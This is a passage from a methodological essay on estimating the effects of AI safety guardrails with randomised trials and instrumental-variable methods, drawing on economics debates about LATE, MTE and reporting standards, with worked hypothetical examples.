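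The averages also cover only the 45 of 134 eligible people who installed the extension correctly and completed both weeks. The researchers paid them a bonus of up to $40 for rating the warnings, so participants probably read more warnings than ordinary users would. A controlled version would be easy to run, since the extension can already check conversations without showing the results. Showing warnings to a random half of participants in the second week would remove the second term in the equation.

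### What the guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials, which it defines as measuring the effect of AI "access or use". That phrase combines two estimands, the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect and the effect of use.

Its template for reporting results is more precise. A researcher names the population and task, what assignment to a form of AI access changed and by how much, the alternative, and the period. For the biology trial, the researcher would report that among 153 novices, assignment to language models plus the internet, rather than the internet alone, lowered completion of the main tasks by an estimated 1.4 percentage points over eight weeks. This is an ITT, and a complier effect would need a separate sentence that also states how use differed between the groups. Monitoring compliance, as the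 guidelines advise, would provide the data for that sentence.

To study variation between people, the guidelines advise researchers to choose subgroups in advance, including subgroups based on experience with AI, and to recruit enough people to compare them. They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The biology trial's per-protocol result had a p-value of 0.025, so it would not meet the stricter threshold.

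An average effect may not be enough in a safety evaluation if a few people account for most of the harm. Dang and Nguyen (2026) found a similar concentration of benefits in *Verified, not generated*, which compared exam marks in a university economics course when half of the course had AI-generated materials checked by a tutor. They estimated the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect of access, since students could ignore the materials. The average gain was 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of it came from the lowest-scoring fifth. The study was not randomised, and the average gain weakened when the researchers removed the lowest marks from the earlier year's results.

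Subgroups defined by experience or earlier marks are not the same as levels of resistance, and the main text of the guidelines does not discuss the marginal treatment effect.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply potential outcomes to developers' decisions. One of their examples is a router that sends harder questions to a larger model, which may then have worse results in the logs only because its questions were harder. A safety router creates the same problem, since the model that receives the most distressed users may appear to cause distress. Frauen and colleagues aim to recover the average outcome if every question went to a given model, but they consider it an open question whether the prompt and other logged information are enough to do this.

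They mention instrumental variables once when discussing alignment, as a way to remove bias from data on people's preferences between responses. They don't cover marginal treatment effects either when discussing alignment and routing. Yet a company that runs a safety router often has to make a marginal decision, such as whether to lower the risk score at which the router intervenes. To make that decision, it needs to know the effect on messages just below the current threshold, which it could estimate by sending a random half of them to the safer model.

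## Switching to other models, spillovers and changing versions

Randomly sending half of borderline messages to a safer model shows how the two models' replies differ. But a user who dislikes the safer reply can take the question to another product, tell other people how to bypass the router, or close the account. The basic LATE and MTE frameworks don't account for these responses. They compare one fixed treatment with one alternative, assume that each user's treatment affects only that user, and require an outcome for every user.

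### What people would otherwise use

The Head Start preschool experiment shows what happens when a treatment has close substitutes. Researchers found small gains in test scores, which later faded. But about a third of the control group attended other preschools, most of them publicly funded. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, split the trial's LATE according to what the compliers would otherwise have done:

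LATE = S × LATE(compared with another preschool) + (1 − S) × LATE(compared with home care)

S is the share of compliers who would have gone to another preschool without an offer. We can calculate it from attendance figures if an offer changes a child's care only by bringing the child into Head Start. Among four-year-olds, an offer raised attendance at Head Start from 12.2% to 78.7% and lowered attendance at other preschools from 38.6% to 11.4%, so S is 27.2/66.5, or 41%. It is 28% for three-year-olds and 34% overall.

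Test scores are harder to divide between the two kinds of compliers. In the control group, some compliers are at home and others are in other preschools, so subtraction can recover an average score for each kind. In the offer group, they are all in Head Start, so we can observe only their joint average. To estimate separate averages, Kline and Walters use differences between households and sites in how an offer changes attendance. They must assume that families' unobserved tastes for each kind of preschool are related to scores in the same way across these households and sites.

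| Head Start compared with | Effect on first-year scores (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the child would otherwise have had | 0.214 | 0.042 |
| Home care | 0.370 | 0.088 |
| Another preschool | −0.093 | 0.154 |

The top row comes from their model, and the ordinary instrumental-variable estimate is 0.247. Head Start seems to help children who would otherwise be at home but do little for the rest, although the estimate for the rest is imprecise (95% interval about −0.39 to 0.21).

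Feller, Grindal and colleagues (2016), in *Compared to What?*, found the same pattern in vocabulary scores from the same trial. They instead made an assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores within each type of child. The agreement makes both assumptions more credible, but both findings come from one trial. As a counterexample, they mention Abecedarian, an earlier programme that had large and lasting effects even though about two-thirds of its control group attended high-quality centres.

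The LATE of a guardrail also depends on which model compliers would otherwise use. Suppose a guarded chatbot reduces monthly harm by 10 percentage points among people who would otherwise use an unguarded model, and by 1 point among people who would otherwise use a rival with its own filter. If 80% of compliers would have used the unguarded model, the LATE is a reduction of 8.2 points. If only 20% would have, it is 2.8 points. Two well-run trials of the same guardrail in different countries could easily differ by this much. The measured benefit would also rise if unguarded models became more popular, even if the guardrail did not improve.

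Kline and Walters show that the combined LATE correctly measures the benefit of extending more offers, as long as the alternatives stay the same and have room for everyone. Developers need the separate effects when an alternative changes, for instance when the rival drops its filter.

Substitution also affects costs. A Head Start place costs about $8,000, but Kline and Walters estimate that the public saves about $6,000 for each child who leaves another preschool. Counting this saving raises the estimated benefit per dollar of net public spending from 1.10 to 1.84. Similarly, a user who switches to a guarded model from a rival that refuses just as many legitimate requests faces no additional refusals, so an evaluator should measure wrongful refusals and benefits against the same alternative.

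### Choosing among several models

A developer might try to separate the alternatives by making two offers, one for its guarded model and one for a lightly filtered model, and including both models in a single two-stage least squares regression. Mogstad and Torgovitsky explain why this usually fails. With three options and three values of the instrument, there are 27 patterns of choice, and ten remain even if no offer pushes anyone away from the option it promotes. The estimate for the guarded model then mixes in effects of the lightly filtered one and gives some groups' effects negative weight.

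Monotonicity needs a new definition when the options have no natural order, as in a choice between a cat, a dog and a bird. Heckman and Pinto (2017) supply one in *Unordered Monotonicity*. For each option, a change in incentives may move some people towards it or some people away from it, but not both. A discount on the guarded model meets this condition if it only draws people from the rival and from an open-weight model. The condition may fail if the advertisement also warns about open-weight models, because the rival might then lose some users to the guarded model and gain others from the open-weight one.

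Even when the condition holds, Heckman and Pinto can identify only a mixture of LATEs with known weights, not each effect in it. *Identifying Effects of Multivalued Treatments* (Lee and Salanié, 2018) allows for more complicated choices but requires enough instruments that vary continuously. A developer can vary the price and speed of its own models but not those of its competitors, so it will often have too few instruments.

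An easier method is to ask people what they would use instead. Mogstad and Torgovitsky describe a study of college subject choice that compared only applicants who had listed the same second choice. Before making a random offer, a developer could ask users what they would choose if the guarded model were unavailable, then estimate a separate LATE for each answer. If the answers are accurate, each LATE compares the guarded model with a single alternative. The developer could check the answers against what the control group later uses, although people who plan to misuse a model have good reason not to answer honestly.

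### When one user's treatment affects another

A child who leaves another preschool for Head Start frees a place there. If that preschool has a waiting list, a second child moves in from home care, and Kline and Walters show that the total gain per complier becomes

LATE + S × LATE(another preschool compared with home care for the child who takes the place)

The trial cannot measure the added term, because the second child's improvement has nothing to do with that child's own offer.

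Guardrails can move harm in a similar way. Suppose every 1,000 accounts produce 10 harmful episodes a month, and a guardrail stops 6 of them. In 3 of those cases, the person tries again from an unguarded account and succeeds. If the developer guards a random half of accounts, it will see 4 episodes per 1,000 guarded accounts and 13 per 1,000 unguarded ones. The difference of 9 exaggerates the guardrail's effect because the second attempts add 3 episodes to the control group. If the developer guards every account and second attempts fail, the rate falls from 10 to 4, a reduction of 6. If those attempts instead succeed on another company's product, total harm falls by only 3.

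Let Y(d, s) be a user's outcome with treatment d when a share s of all users has the guardrail. The effect of a full rollout is

E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] = E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, s)] + E[Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

A trial estimates only the first term on the right. In the example, the three terms are −9, 0 and +3.

Guarding just 1% of accounts almost eliminates the last term, since the displaced episodes are spread over 99 times as many unguarded accounts. The middle term remains a problem. Few people encounter a guardrail that covers 1% of accounts, so its weaknesses are less likely to be found and shared. After a full rollout, what a few users discover can spread to many. If this raises the rate on guarded accounts from 4 to 7, the trial will have shown a reduction of 6, but the rollout will achieve a reduction of only 3. An MTE curve estimated from the trial would also be wrong,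 because this change violates policy invariance.

Spillovers can also make a guardrail look less effective than it is. Someone who reads a warning may pass it on to a friend in the control group, which makes the friend safer and shrinks the difference between the groups.

One remedy is to randomise whole groups whose members influence each other, such as schools, companies or sets of linked accounts. To learn how the effect changes with coverage, the developer can randomly assign each group a coverage of 10%, 50% or 90%, then guard that percentage of its users, chosen at random. This gives estimates of Y(1, s) and Y(0, s) at three values of s.

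Randomising whole groups needs many more users, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. The required number rises by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members' outcomes. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the trial needs about six times as many users. Grouping also does nothing about information that people post publicly, which can reach every group at once. For that, the developer has to keep measuring after the rollout, ideally with a small random group that still lacks the guardrail.

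### One label, several versions

A refusal may be a single sentence, a long explanation, a partial answer or a referral to a helpline. If an evaluator records them all as D = 1, the result is an average over versions. Harris (2022), in *Interpreting Instrumental Variable Estimands with Unobserved Treatment Heterogeneity*, works out what this average contains when nobody has recorded the versions:

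LATE formula = Σ [ (share moved into version v × their average effect) − (share moved out of version v × their average effect) ] / (change in take-up of any version)

Each effect compares version v with no treatment. If the instrument only moves people from no treatment into some version, all the weights are positive. In a hypothetical example, a curt refusal lowers a user's harm by 2 points and a referral lowers it by 10. A pop-up that moves three-quarters of its compliers to curt refusals and a quarter to referrals gives an estimate of 4 points. If the proportions are reversed, the estimate is 8 points.

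An instrument that moves people between versions can produce a meaningless estimate even if each version has the same effect on everyone. Harris imagines a scholarship for subjects with low returns. Some people enter college because of it, and an equal number switch to these subjects from ones whose returns are twice as high. The gains and losses cancel, so the estimated return to college is zero, although every kind of college raises earnings. A pop-up for a light form of strict mode could cause the same problem if it attracted new users but also led users of the full form to downgrade.

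Updates create versions over time. Say a guardrail reduces harm by 8 points until an update halfway through a study, and by 4 points afterwards. If the offer raises take-up by 10 percentage points in the first half and by 30 in the second, the pooled estimate is

(0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 5 points

This figure matches neither version's effect nor their simple average of 6. Analysing each half separately recovers the 8 and the 4, but the drop doesn't prove that the update weakened the guardrail, because the second half has three times as many compliers and the new ones may benefit less. Kireyev's estimates for GPT-4 have the same ambiguity. The effect of a refusal shrank from one version to the next, but both the model and its users may have changed.

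To separate the two explanations, the developer has to assign the old and new versions at random during the same weeks. At a minimum, it should log which version produced each response, including in the control group, because an update to the unguarded model changes what the guardrail is compared with. A company that expects to keep updating may prefer to evaluate the guardrail with all its updates. That is a legitimate treatment, but the result applies to future versions only if they resemble the ones in the study.

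The choice of instrument can also help. Harris finds higher returns to college when the instrument is local job conditions than when it is distance to a college. He suggests that poor job prospects make the alternative to college less attractive without steering people towards any particular kind of college. Similarly, a developer could make the unguarded mode slightly slower rather than promote one form of strict mode. The delay must not affect harm among people who stay unguarded, because that would violate exclusion.

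### Users who disappear from the data

When users leave a platform, the developer usually cannot observe what happens to them. In the guardrail example, a mandate would have lowered the rate of harm from 15.92 to 10 per 1,000 if everyone had stayed. If all the never-takers had left instead, the platform's rate would have fallen further, to 9.2, because they were the users at highest risk. The mandate would have appeared more effective but protected nobody. For every 1,000 original users, 10.4 episodes a month would have occurred elsewhere, or more if the users who left had chosen a riskier product.

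Economists face this problem whenever a policy changes who has an outcome to measure. *Treatment effects for marginal decision-makers* (Deng, 2025), a preliminary note, discusses a Belgian tax exemption for firms that hire their first employee. Only firms that hire have wages to measure, and the exemption leads some firms to hire that otherwise would not have. Average pay among new employers can therefore change even if no firm changes what it would pay.

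Deng contrasts his approach, which models each firm's chance of hiring, with bounds that David Lee proposed in 2009. Lee's method estimates the effect only for people whose outcomes the analyst would observe with or without the treatment. To apply it to a guardrail, the analyst assumes that the guardrail drives some users away but never persuades anyone to stay. The control group then contains some people who would have left if treated. The analyst knows how many there are but not who they are, so he or she calculates the effect twice to get the two bounds, once after removing that share of the control group with the worst outcomes and once after removing the same share with the best.

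When harms are rare, these bounds are very sensitive to users leaving. Suppose the observed harm rate is 20 per 1,000 in the control group and 12 per 1,000 among treated users who stayed.

| Share of control users who would have left if treated | Control rate among those who would have stayed | Effect of the guardrail on them, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.1 to 20.1 | 3.1 to 8.1 fewer |
| 5% | 0 to 21.1 | 12 more to 9.1 fewer |

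In the bottom row, 50 of every 1,000 control users would have left with the guardrail, and they could include all 20 who were harmed, so we can't tell from the data whether the guardrail helped. A trial is informative about a rare harm only if the rate of extra departures is lower than the rate of harm.

Departures on this scale are common even in careful trials. Feller and colleagues report that in the Head Start trial, 24% of the control group had no vocabulary score after the first year, compared with 13% of the children offered a place. If an offer never made a family harder to reach, Lee's method would remove about 13% of the scores in the offer group. Because vocabulary scores vary smoothly, removing them leaves less uncertainty about the effect than it would with a rare yes-or-no outcome.

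A developer can plan for departures by counting harm per user originally assigned, rather than per user remaining, and by getting permission at the start to contact people who leave. If 5,000 users leave, it could choose 500 at random, pay them well to answer a survey about what they use now and what has happened since, and give each answer a weight of ten. This recovers the missing outcomes if nearly all 500 reply truthfully. For people who left because the guardrail blocked something harmful, the developer would need evidence from other sources, such as reports from victims or from the services they moved to.

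## Which effect a safety evaluation should report

A developer that could follow every user who left would still have to decide which users' average effect to publish. Economists debated this choice in a series of papers around 2010, and their arguments apply fairly directly to safety evaluations.

### The dispute over the LATE

In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, Deaton (2010) imagines that the World Bank wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The instrument is the government's designation of some cities as infrastructure zones. If stations help some cities more than others, the estimate is an average effect over the cities that built a station because of the designation, and another instrument would give an average over other cities. Researchers normally define a quantity before looking for a way to estimate it, but here the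 choice of instrument determines the quantity. Deaton objects that researchers have some control over what they estimate, yet accept whatever the instrument gives them and then claim it is what they were looking for.

Angus Deaton writes, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." He objects that nobody describes in advance the group it averages over, and he thinks researchers should be trying to explain why effects vary. He doesn't mind that the LATE is local, since many good estimates are.

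In the guardrail example, the LATE depends heavily on the instrument. The guardrail reduced harm by 2 + 16u episodes per 1,000 users at resistance u. An offer that raised take-up from 10% to 20% would give a LATE of 4.4, and one that raised it from 80% to 90% would give a LATE of 15.6. Both would be correct for the same guardrail in the same month. If a developer picked an offer for convenience, the guardrail's reported effect would depend on the design of a button. A developer that suspected how the effect varied with resistance could pick the offer that made the guardrail look more effective.

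Heckman and Urzua (2010) argue in *Comparing IV With Structural Models* that researchers should choose an estimator that can answer a well-posed question with minimal assumptions. Their lecture slides on the paper (Heckman and Urzúa, 2021, *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models*) discuss young Americans who can drop out of high school, graduate, or take an equivalency exam called the GED. Making the GED easier attracts both people who would have dropped out and people who would have graduated. An instrumental-variable estimate combines the effects on the two groups, so it can be zero when one group gains and the other loses.

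An evaluation of a guarded chatbot could also estimate an effect of zero if an advertisement drew users from both an unguarded model and a stricter rival. A developer that took this zero as the effect of the guardrail would miss the chance to advertise only to users of the unguarded model.

*Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens 2009) replies to both papers. Imbens agrees that the LATE is often not the effect researchers set out to estimate, but says they report it because the data are much less informative about people other than compliers. His example is a study that used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. The compliers are men who served because of their lottery number. They are the right people to study if the government wants to compensate men who were drafted against their will, though the whole population may matter more if it is considering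 a more universal draft. Any men who avoided the draft through poor health are never-takers, so estimating the effect on them requires further assumptions, and Imbens wants researchers to report that estimate separately from the LATE.

He also argues against reporting only a range of possible effects for the whole population. In his example, half the patients in a drug trial are compliers and half are never-takers. The drug lowers the compliers' survival rate by 1/8 in one version and raises it by 1/8 in the other. In both versions, the effect of treating everyone could be anywhere from −1/4 to 1/4, so a reader who saw only the range would miss this important difference. The survival rates in a footnote to the working paper do not give the same range in both versions, but the example works if 3/8 of the never-takers survive without the drug in the first version and 5/8 in the second.

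This argument is convincing when deciding whether to treat everyone or no one, since "everyone" includes the compliers. It is much weaker for a mandate, which changes nothing for compliers who already have the guardrail. As the worked example showed, a mandate can either prevent or cause harm with the same LATE of 7.6.

Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, seeks a middle way between the two approaches. He distinguishes three tasks: evaluating a past policy, forecasting its effects in a new setting, and forecasting the effects of an untried policy. Structural models, which specify how people choose and what follows from their choices, can address all three, but Heckman admits that they are often hard to compute, replicate and check. Simpler evaluations are more transparent but, in his view, address only the first task.

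His solution draws on Jacob Marschak's 1953 observation that many policy questions require only some combination of a model's parameters. To forecast the effect of a slightly larger discount, a developer needs the average effect on users who are close to accepting the guardrail. It does not need to know how much of their reluctance comes from slow answers and how much from annoyance at being refused. The MTE provides that average if past discounts have varied enough. After a trial of a single offer, though, the MTE is mainly useful for identifying what evidence is missing.

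Mogstad and Torgovitsky separate the question of whether LATEs are interesting from how researchers come to report them. They criticise *reverse engineering*, in which a researcher starts with a familiar estimator and looks for an attractive interpretation of the result. They prefer *forward engineering*, which starts from a stated target. This is probably the most useful advice in the dispute for a safety team, because it can change how the team designs the trial. A team that writes down "the effect of a mandate on people who decline the guardrail" as its target will see before the trial starts that it should randomise the guardrail itself among those people, not just the offer of it.

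The two sides have since moved closer. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, says that supporters and critics of trials have learned from one another to some extent, and Todd and Wolpin (2023) argue for combining trials with structural models. Imbens had described one way to do this, in which a researcher fits a model to observational data, uses it to predict an experiment's result, and trusts its other forecasts more if the prediction is right. Medical researchers have had a similar argument. Swanson and Hernán (2014) note that several authors have questioned how useful the LATE is for clinical and policy decisions.

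### Matching the effect to the decision

Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision is specific. In the table, which uses the guardrail example, the developer has already made its offer to everyone, so 60% of users have the guardrail. The second row is about that past offer, which raised take-up from 10% to 60%. The last row compares everyone having the guardrail with no one having it.

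| Decision | Effect to estimate | Episodes prevented per 1,000 people whose treatment differs | Episodes prevented per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an optional guardrail instead of withdrawing it | ATT | 6.8 | 4.08 |
| Make the same offer to similar users | ITT, with the LATE for the effect of use | 7.6 (LATE) | 3.8 (ITT) |
| Strengthen the offer, raising take-up to 70% | PRTE | 12.4 | 1.24 |
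| Make the guardrail compulsory, or retire the unguarded version | Effect on those now untreated | 14.8 | 5.92 |
| Choose one version for a fixed body of traffic | ATE over that traffic | 10 | 10 |

The developer can read only the second row directly from its trial. For the first row, it also needs to know the always-takers' risk without the guardrail. If the guardrail never raises anyone's risk, and the always-takers' risk without it is no higher than the compliers', the ATT must lie between 6.3 and 7.8. This range is narrow because compliers make up five-sixths of the guardrail's users. A trial can therefore be quite useful for deciding whether to keep a safeguard, even if the developer learns little from it about a mandate.

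The ATE of 10 is the sum of the 4.08 episodes that the optional guardrail already prevents and the 5.92 more that a mandate would prevent. A developer with 60% take-up could therefore prevent 5.92 more episodes by mandating the guardrail or 4.08 fewer by removing it, but it could not prevent 10 more. The ATE is the right figure when users don't choose the model, for example when a company picks one to summarise documents inside its own product. An evaluator can then run both models on a representative sample of those documents and compare the results.

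Using the wrong row can reverse a decision. Suppose the developer thinks a mandate is worth the extra refusals of legitimate requests only if it prevents at least 12 episodes per 1,000 people newly covered. The mandate would prevent 14.8, so it meets the threshold. But if the developer relied on the LATE of 7.6 or the ATE of 10, it would leave the guardrail optional.

Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, give the example of a college outreach programme. If the students it persuades to attend gain much more than average, the ATE and the ATT both understate the effect of college on them.

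The last two columns of the table also report different quantities. Heckman defines the PRTE as the total change in the average outcome, whereas Carneiro and colleagues divide that change by the number of people moved into treatment. Zhou and Opacic prefer the second version when treatment is expensive and only a small expansion is possible. For a guardrail, the limiting factor may instead be the wrongful refusals that each additional user faces. A developer with a limit on refusals should therefore use the effect per person moved, and one that wants to know how much harm will remain should use the total.

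Changing a default changes the offer, so its evaluation should also report a PRTE. The people it brings in may differ from those a discount would attract. Past data can mislead when several incentives have changed together. Heckman (2023) warns in lecture slides that using correlated instruments one at a time doesn't generally give the effect of changing one while the others stay fixed. For example, if a developer has usually offered its largest discounts alongside its most prominent buttons, an analysis of discounts alone will not predict the effect of offering a discount without changing the button.

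### Who is made worse off

Even the right average can hide the harm a safeguard does to some people. Deaton points out that a trial could show an average benefit even if the treatment hurt nearly everyone and helped a few people enormously. Suppose a guardrail raises distress by 1 point on some scale for 900 of 1,000 users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 100. Average distress falls by 1.1 points, even though 90% of users are worse off.

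For a rare yes-or-no harm, the trial puts a limit on how many people this can be. In the guardrail example, 9.4 of every 1,000 compliers have a harmful episode with the guardrail and 17 have one without it. Let b be the number who would have an episode either way. Then

caused by the guardrail = 9.4 − b

prevented by the guardrail = 17 − b

Since b can't be negative or exceed 9.4, the guardrail causes an episode for between 0 and 9.4 of every 1,000 compliers.

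| Among 1,000 compliers | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Episode either way | 9.4 | 0 |
| Episode only without the guardrail | 7.6 | 17 |
| Episode only with the guardrail | 0 | 9.4 |
| No episode either way | 983 | 973.6 |

The net reduction is 7.6 in both columns. A larger trial would give more precise estimates of the 9.4 and the 17 but would provide no information about b, because nobody can observe the same person in the same month both with and without the guardrail. Heckman notes that this problem affects every method, including experiments, and cites earlier work on it by Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997). The limits apply only to compliers.

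A high upper limit may reflect chance in who has an episode rather than a group of people for whom the guardrail is dangerous. Suppose the guardrail lowers every complier's risk from 17 to 9.4 per 1,000, and chance decides who has an episode, independently with and without the guardrail. Then only about 0.16 per 1,000 compliers would have an episode in both cases, and 9.24 would have one only with the guardrail, even though it lowers everyone's risk.

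Comparing subgroups can help find such a group. Suppose half the compliers use the chatbot mainly for work and half use it mainly for company. The guardrail lowers the rate among the work users from 32 to 12 per 1,000 and raises it among the company users from 2 to 6.8. The averages are still 17 and 9.4. But the guardrail must cause at least 4.8 episodes per 1,000 company users, so it causes at least 2.4 per 1,000 compliers overall.

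The developer has to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because a long enough search will find one in which the safeguard seems to fail. Deaton recalls a large trial that clearly showed that aspirin helps after a heart attack. A later analysis of the same data found no significant effect among patients born under Libra or Gemini.

Once the average is known, it is a moral question whether the number harmed also matters. Imbens cites Charles Manski's argument that a planner who wants the best overall distribution of outcomes needs to know only the distribution under each policy. For such a planner, preventing 7.6 episodes and causing none is as good as preventing 17 and causing 9.4. Deaton disagrees, writing that even if a drug saves lives on average, we need to know whether it benefits everyone or kills some people while saving more. His view seems harder to dismiss when the guardrail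 is mandated than when it is offered, because some of the people a mandate harms will have explicitly refused the guardrail.

### Weighting by severity

A count of harmful episodes treats a distressing conversation and a suicide attempt as equal. Suppose the compliers' episodes divide as follows.

| Per 1,000 compliers | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 14 | 7 |
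| Serious | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Life-threatening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All episodes | 17 | 9.4 |
| Weighted 1, 5 and 20 | 36.5 | 31 |
| Weighted 1, 10 and 100 | 89 | 103 |

The guardrail is beneficial under the first set of weights and harmful under the second. According to Deaton, the choice of weights would not matter if one distribution of outcomes were better than the other throughout. To meet this condition, the guardrail would have to reduce the number of episodes at or above every level of severity. It reduces the number that are "mild or worse" and the number that are "serious or worse", but not the number that are "life-threatening".

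Heavy weights also magnify chance errors. Suppose the trial has 100,000 users in each arm and about 0.6 per 1,000 of them have a life-threatening episode. The 95% margin of error on the complier effect for these episodes is about ±0.43 per 1,000, which is larger than the increase of 0.3 in the table. A weight of 100 turns that margin into ±43 points, while the weighted totals differ by only 14. A developer should therefore choose the weights in advance and publish the unweighted counts beside the total, so that readers can apply their own weights and see how few severe cases the result depends on.

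### A minimum report

Readers could match a trial to their own decision if its report included seven items. The table lists them for the guardrail trial, with 100,000 users in each arm and 95% margins of error.

| Item | Guardrail trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Users of this chatbot, followed for one month |
| Alternative | The same chatbot without the guardrail |
| Take-up | 10% without the offer, 60% with it |
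| ITT | 3.8 fewer episodes per 1,000 users offered the guardrail (±1.2) |
| Complier effect | 7.6 fewer per 1,000 compliers (±2.3) |
| Untreated share | 40% after the offer, with 26 episodes per 1,000 |
| Range for the untreated, per 1,000 of them | From 974 more to 26 fewer with no added assumption; 0 to 26 fewer if the guardrail never raises risk; 0 to 16.6 fewer if, in addition, risk with the guardrail does not fall as resistance rises |

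The ITT and the LATE can each be misread without the other. If an offer raised take-up by only one percentage point, a LATE of 7.6 per 1,000 would correspond to an ITT of 0.076. A company that published only the LATE could make a safeguard that hardly anyone used seem important, while publishing only the ITT could make an effective safeguard seem useless when few people used it only because its button was hard to see.

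The first four items overlap with existing guidelines for AI trials. The last two are less common, but a company or regulator considering a mandate would need them. An evaluator who gives a single estimate for the untreated should state the assumption behind it. If the assumption is that everyone benefits equally, readers should know that *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this generally unrealistic because, for example, severely affected patients may benefit more or less than others. For a compulsory safeguard, the evaluator should also report the range for the number of people harmed.

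### The case against a longer report

The most practical objection is that the developer has to run a randomised offer, record take-up in both arms and follow people who decline. Some of this is less work than it sounds. Alibaba's study of its AI assistant already reported the population, the alternative, take-up, the ITT and the effect of use, and calculating a range for the untreated takes only arithmetic. But a trial takes time and the product keeps changing, so the results may describe a version that no longer exists.

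Imbens discusses this problem with an example in which California is considering smaller classes and has three studies to learn from: an experiment in Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools, and one that used natural variation in Connecticut. None of them estimates the effect of smaller classes in California, and a new experiment there might take five years. He would use all three, weighting each according to its age, how closely its pupils and outcomes match California's, and how credible its causal claim is. A safety team could likewise combine a trial of last year's guardrail with a replay of this year's conversations through the new one. The trial gives better evidence about effects on people, but the replay is more up to date. Requiring a complete report for every update would probably delay useful safeguards.

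Statistical power is a harder problem. The guardrail trial measured the complier effect with a margin of error of ±2.3 because half its users were compliers. If only 5% were, the same precision would require about 100 times as many users, or about 10 million in each arm. Small companies could not run such a trial, and even large ones could not run it for every age group and country. When a trial is too small for this precision, reporting the complier effect with its margin of error is still harmless, but it won't inform many decisions.

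A range such as "0 to 16.6 fewer" can also suggest false precision, because it looks like a measurement although its upper end depends on an assumption about people who never used the guardrail. Readers may take the midpoint as the best estimate, and a company that wants a favourable result can look for assumptions that exclude the unfavourable end. Listing the ranges one assumption at a time makes this easier to notice, though someone can still quote only the last range.

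Finally, some safeguards address harms that no trial of ordinary users could measure. Suppose a filter blocks help with biological weapons, and perhaps ten people among 100 million users would seriously misuse that help. A trial with 200,000 users would most likely include none of them. The estimated ITT and LATE for this harm would then both be zero whether or not the filter worked, and publishing these estimates could mislead people into thinking that the filter did nothing. Imbens warns against avoiding important questions because randomisation is difficult, and points out that scientists came to accept, without a direct experiment, that smoking causes lung cancer. A developer would learn more about such a filter by having specialists try to get past it and recording what they obtained.
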